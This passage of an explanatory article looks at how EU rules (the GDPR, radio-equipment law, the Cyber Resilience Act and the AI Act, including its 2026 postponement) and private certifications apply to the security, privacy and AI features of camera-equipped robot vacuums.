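| IoT Security Rating, Diamond level | UL Solutions | Attack tests and an inspection of the device's program code |

All three certificates mainly concern the device. EN 303 645 covers how a device interacts with online services, but not the services themselves. A vacuum could have a strong password, encrypted traffic and signed updates while the server sent its video to the wrong customer. The certificates may therefore have been accurate, but a buyer who saw all three would reasonably have assumed that someone had tested the route from the camera to the phone.

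The compliance checks lack a simple test in which a tester registers two vacuums to two accounts, logs in to the first account and requests the map, photos and video from the second account's vacuum. The server must refuse every request. After the incident, TÜV SÜD carried out an attack test of a Romo model and the DJI Home app and found no vulnerabilities of medium severity or worse. DJI's summary does not list the servers as a separate subject of the test.

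Ecovacs's certifications at the time of the attacks are harder to establish. Are We Screwed, a website that compares makers' claims with official filings, links the model code DEX86 to the Deebot X2 Omni. Ecovacs's *Security Certification and White Paper* lists that code under EN 303 645 but not under the UL rating or the radio rules. The list is undated, so the company may have obtained the certificate after the attacks.

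A company-wide certificate can have a narrow scope. According to the same list, Ecovacs is certified under ISO 27701, a standard for managing personal data, but the stated scope for its app is users in China. A TÜV Rheinland privacy certificate also covers the Ecovacs app and server. The PIN flaw fell within that certificate's scope, so if the certificate predates the repair, the assessors missed the flaw. EN 303 645 is also supposed to address unchecked updates like those in the CISA advisory.

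Certifiers can look beyond the device. TÜV SÜD advertises a scheme, first applied to a robot vacuum, that covers how a company handles security incidents, patches and subcontractors. The certificate lasts three years, with annual inspections. An assessor working this way could have asked iRobot whether labellers were able to save pictures, though iRobot would have had to grant access to Scale AI's systems.

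*Vacuum robot security and privacy* (Giese, 2023) reports that by 2023 most camera vacuums had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland or TÜV SÜD. It gives the Roborock S6 MaxV as an example of confusing advertising, because the maker claimed that camera images never left the robot and, on the same page, that owners could watch their pets remotely. Both claims could be true if the first applied only to obstacle recognition, which buyers would have had to guess.

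### An impact assessment for a camera vacuum

The GDPR's household exemption normally covers the vacuum's owner but not the manufacturer, which is the controller for its cloud service. Because the camera films people in their homes, including children and guests, the manufacturer would probably have to write a data protection impact assessment before launch.

| Data and purpose | Main risk | Measure | Remaining risk |
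|---|---|---|---|
| Floor map, to plan the route | A stranger learns the layout of the home | Keep the map on the robot | Somebody recovers it from a resold robot |
| Obstacle photos, to avoid cables and pets | Staff or hackers see people undressed | Recognise objects on the device and delete each photo immediately | A later update starts to upload photos |
| Live video and sound, to check on the home | An intruder watches | Switch off by default and encrypt so that only the owner's phone can decrypt | The owner secretly watches a partner or a cleaner |
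| Training photos, to improve recognition | Labellers share them | Ask separately, blur people before upload, block exports | The blurring fails, or a labeller photographs the screen |

Some makers already use such measures. Arlec and Roborock told the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE that their vacuums keep the map on the robot (*What your robot vacuum knows about you*). DJI offers automatic deletion of footage every 14 days and has announced a mode in which its Romo vacuum uploads no video or maps.

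Regular deletion reduces the number of photos a leak can expose. If a vacuum runs five times a week and uploads ten photos each time, its maker holds 2,600 photos of the home after a year. With deletion every 14 days, the maker holds about 100. A fault that exposed 7,000 homes would then reveal 700,000 photos instead of 18.2 million. That would still be a serious leak, and deletion does not protect live video. Processing the photos on the robot would leave none on the server.

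Using owners' photos for training needs a separate calculation. Suppose 10,000 owners each contribute 100 photos, one photo in 20 shows a person, and the blurring software catches 99% of those. Of the million photos, 50,000 show people, and 500 of these reach the labellers unblurred. The assessment should state that number, because "we blur people" suggests that it is zero. If the remaining risk is high, the GDPR requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

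The third row includes a risk that no security certificate addresses. Encryption keeps strangers out, but it does not stop a controlling partner who has the password from watching through the camera. The vacuum could announce aloud that someone is watching and repeat this every minute, with no setting to silence it. Some owners would consider this a defect because the announcement would also alert a burglar.

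### How an authority examines Article 25

Data protection authorities do not approve products before sale. They usually investigate after a complaint, a reported breach or a news story. An authority can demand documents, enter premises, inspect equipment and order changes. It checks compliance with Article 25, which requires data protection by design, by examining which measures the controller chose, when it chose them and whether it can demonstrate that they work. Violating Article 25 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

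The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona used face recognition at some of its shops to detect people whom courts had banned from them. The system scanned everyone who came in, including children, and deleted the data of non-matching faces within a fraction of a second. In July 2021, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, nevertheless found that Mercadona had no legal basis for the scanning, collected more data than necessary, informed customers inadequately and wrote an incomplete impact assessment.

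Of the €3.15 million fine, €500,000 was for breaching Article 25. Mercadona stopped using the system and paid a reduced total of €2.52 million. The case depended on the system's purpose and the company's documents, so a test showing that the system deleted data quickly would not have revealed the problem. A vacuum maker that relied on rapid deletion would still have to explain why its robot needed to film people, when a low-mounted sensor might be enough to avoid chair legs.

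Such a case can take years, and it starts only once someone has found something to complain about. Product law adds checks before a product goes on sale.

### Who checks a vacuum, and when

| Rules | Who performs the check | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-equipment rules on security and privacy | The manufacturer or an outside body | August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the manufacturer | Reporting from September 2026, main duties from December 2027 |
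| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | The provider or an outside body, depending on the use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | As the product's own law prescribes | 2 August 2028 |

A vacuum with Wi-Fi counts as radio equipment. Since 1 August 2025, the Radio Equipment Directive has required connected devices to avoid harming networks and, if they process personal data, to protect those data and users' privacy. The EN 18031 standards turn these duties into requirements for access control, updates, encrypted storage, deletion and other functions. For each function, an assessor reviews the manufacturer's documented reasoning and then tests whether the device works as documented.

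A manufacturer that fully applies a harmonised standard can assess its own product. The alternative, according to slides by the testing company Bureau Veritas, is a type examination by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a national government. The EU accepted the EN 18031 standards in January 2025 with restrictions. For example, if users can choose to have no password, the standard gives no presumption of compliance, and the manufacturer needs the outside examination. Once a vacuum is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can buy it, test it and order it off the market.

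DJI chose the stricter route, and TÜV Rheinland examined the Romo. The server fault still went unnoticed, because radio-equipment law regulates the equipment.

### The Cyber Resilience Act extends to the cloud

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act closes part of this gap. It covers "products with digital elements" and any remote data processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A Romo owner cannot watch live video through the app without DJI's servers, so those servers should fall within the assessment. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must prevent unauthorised access, ship products with secure default settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

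The manufacturer must also limit the data a product processes to what is needed for its intended purpose. Unlike the duty in Article 25, this one applies even if the manufacturer never handles the data.

Under the act, most manufacturers may assess their own products. Makers of products classed as important, which include home security cameras and baby monitors, need an outside assessment unless they apply harmonised standards or an equivalent scheme. A robot vacuum whose core function is cleaning would probably not be classed as important, even if its camera can also be used to monitor the living room.

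The reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An attack like the one on the Deebots would have to be reported. The Romo fault might not, if DJI is right that the activity came mainly from researchers, because the duty concerns malicious exploitation. The act would also do little about iRobot's labellers, because a vacuum doesn't need a labelling contractor in Venezuela to work.

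### When a vacuum becomes high-risk AI

An ordinary camera vacuum that recognises socks would normally carry minimal risk under the AI Act and face no special assessment. It could become high-risk through either of the two classification routes described in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Under the product-safety route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside assessment. Software that steers a robot vacuum around socks is unlikely to qualify as a safety component, but software that keeps a heavy cleaning robot from running into people might. Voluntarily paying for a certificate does not make a manufacturer's AI high-risk.

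The other route is a list of uses. According to European Commission's *AI Act*, this includes remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. Small changes to the same vacuum can therefore alter its legal position:

- A vacuum that distinguishes people from pets identifies nobody and remains in the minimal-risk group.
- A vacuum that unlocks its settings when the owner looks into the camera only verifies a claimed identity, which the list excludes.
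- A vacuum that recognises each member of the family from across the room, without their doing anything, probably performs remote biometric identification and is high-risk.
- A vacuum that infers from a face or a tone of voice that someone is sad, perhaps in order to clean more quietly, is high-risk.
- The same mood detection in an office or a school is generally illegal. The ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

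A company can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company cannot use this exception if the system profiles people, as one that records a family's moods surely would.

The act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad, so it helps to apply them to the vacuum that detects sadness.

| Requirement | What it could mean for this vacuum |
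|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify harms such as a partner reading the mood history, and test the remedies |
| Data quality | Train and test on faces of different ages, skin tones and cultures |
| Technical documentation | Explain how the software gets from a face to "sad" |
| Logging | Record events that help trace failures |
| Instructions | State the error rates and the conditions in which the system fails |
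| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and switch off the function |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Meet declared error rates and resist manipulation |

Software that infers mood is hard to test because people may smile when they are sad, which makes the correct answers hard to establish. A developer could compare the software's answers with volunteers' reports of their own mood, but this would measure agreement with self-reports. Logging also conflicts with data minimisation, as it does with the robot bear's recorder.

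The act leaves another gap in private homes. It requires the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system, to tell people that emotion recognition is in use, but the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A family would therefore not have to tell a babysitter that its vacuum recognises emotions, although a hotel using the same vacuum would have to tell its guests.

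### Self-assessment or an outside body

For most listed uses, the company that puts the AI system on the market (the provider) assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Carmakers, by contrast, need an authority's approval for every new vehicle type.

The act treats biometrics more strictly. A provider of emotion recognition or remote biometric identification can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent EU specifications, in full. Otherwise a notified body must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. That body can request access to the training data and carry out further tests if the provider's evidence is insufficient.

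Whether a company can assess its own mood-reading vacuum depends on standards that are still unfinished. The European Parliament's briefing reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, while the others remained in development. Until those are complete, a company that wanted to sell the vacuum under the new rules would have to use a notified body. After that, it could assess itself, so completing the standards may reduce outside scrutiny.

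After the sale, the provider must follow a plan for collecting evidence on how the system performs. It must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. Monitoring works well for complaints that reach the manufacturer, but a family will not complain if they never learn that the vacuum misreads their grandmother.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

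The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed them. The European Parliament cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. In November 2027, a company could therefore sell vacuums that recognise emotions without a high-risk assessment.

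The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the press release on the final vote in June, summarises the amendment's treatment of machinery as "No overlapping rules for machinery product safety". Makers of machines with AI safety functions should therefore be able to rely on machinery law instead of proving the same thing twice. This simplification concerns product safety and does not remove emotion recognition from the separate list of high-risk uses. A cleaning robot that counts as machinery must also still comply with the GDPR.

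In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing this. The postponement is easier to defend for biometric products than Raposo's general criticism suggests, because without standards, assessors in two countries might judge the same vacuum differently. But people who live with such a product have to wait longer for any assessment, and the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines.

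### Training on pictures of other people's homes

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR that would affect what a manufacturer may do with pictures it has already collected. The proposals would explicitly recognise "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI. Under this basis, a company does not need consent from the people in the data but must weigh its own interest against theirs. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's proposal included an unconditional right to object to such training. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a text that refers instead to the GDPR's existing right to object, under which a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. Neither version is law yet.

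Supporters say the changes would simplify the law by giving companies a clear legal basis, where they now risk having authorities interpret the law differently. Angle's argument for iRobot also applies, because a vacuum trained only on tidy laboratory rooms will perform badly in real ones. Getting consent from everyone who might walk past a robot is also nearly impossible.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, argues that people would have to justify their objections while companies carried on using the data. Opponents also doubt that those affected would find out in time. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, says the first hurdle is knowing that somebody has filmed you. In a HateAid study that Soares cites, 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. The activist Theresia Crone adds that it is very difficult to prove that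 a company has trained on a particular person's data.

The need for realistic pictures is a good reason to collect some, but a weaker reason to override people who refuse. If 2% of a vacuum maker's customers objected, it would still have pictures from the other 98%, and it could pay volunteers for more if it told them who would see the pictures. The Commission's unconditional right would therefore be a small burden on manufacturers. It would mainly help owners, because a guest photographed asleep on the sofa may never learn that the manufacturer has the picture, and so may never object.
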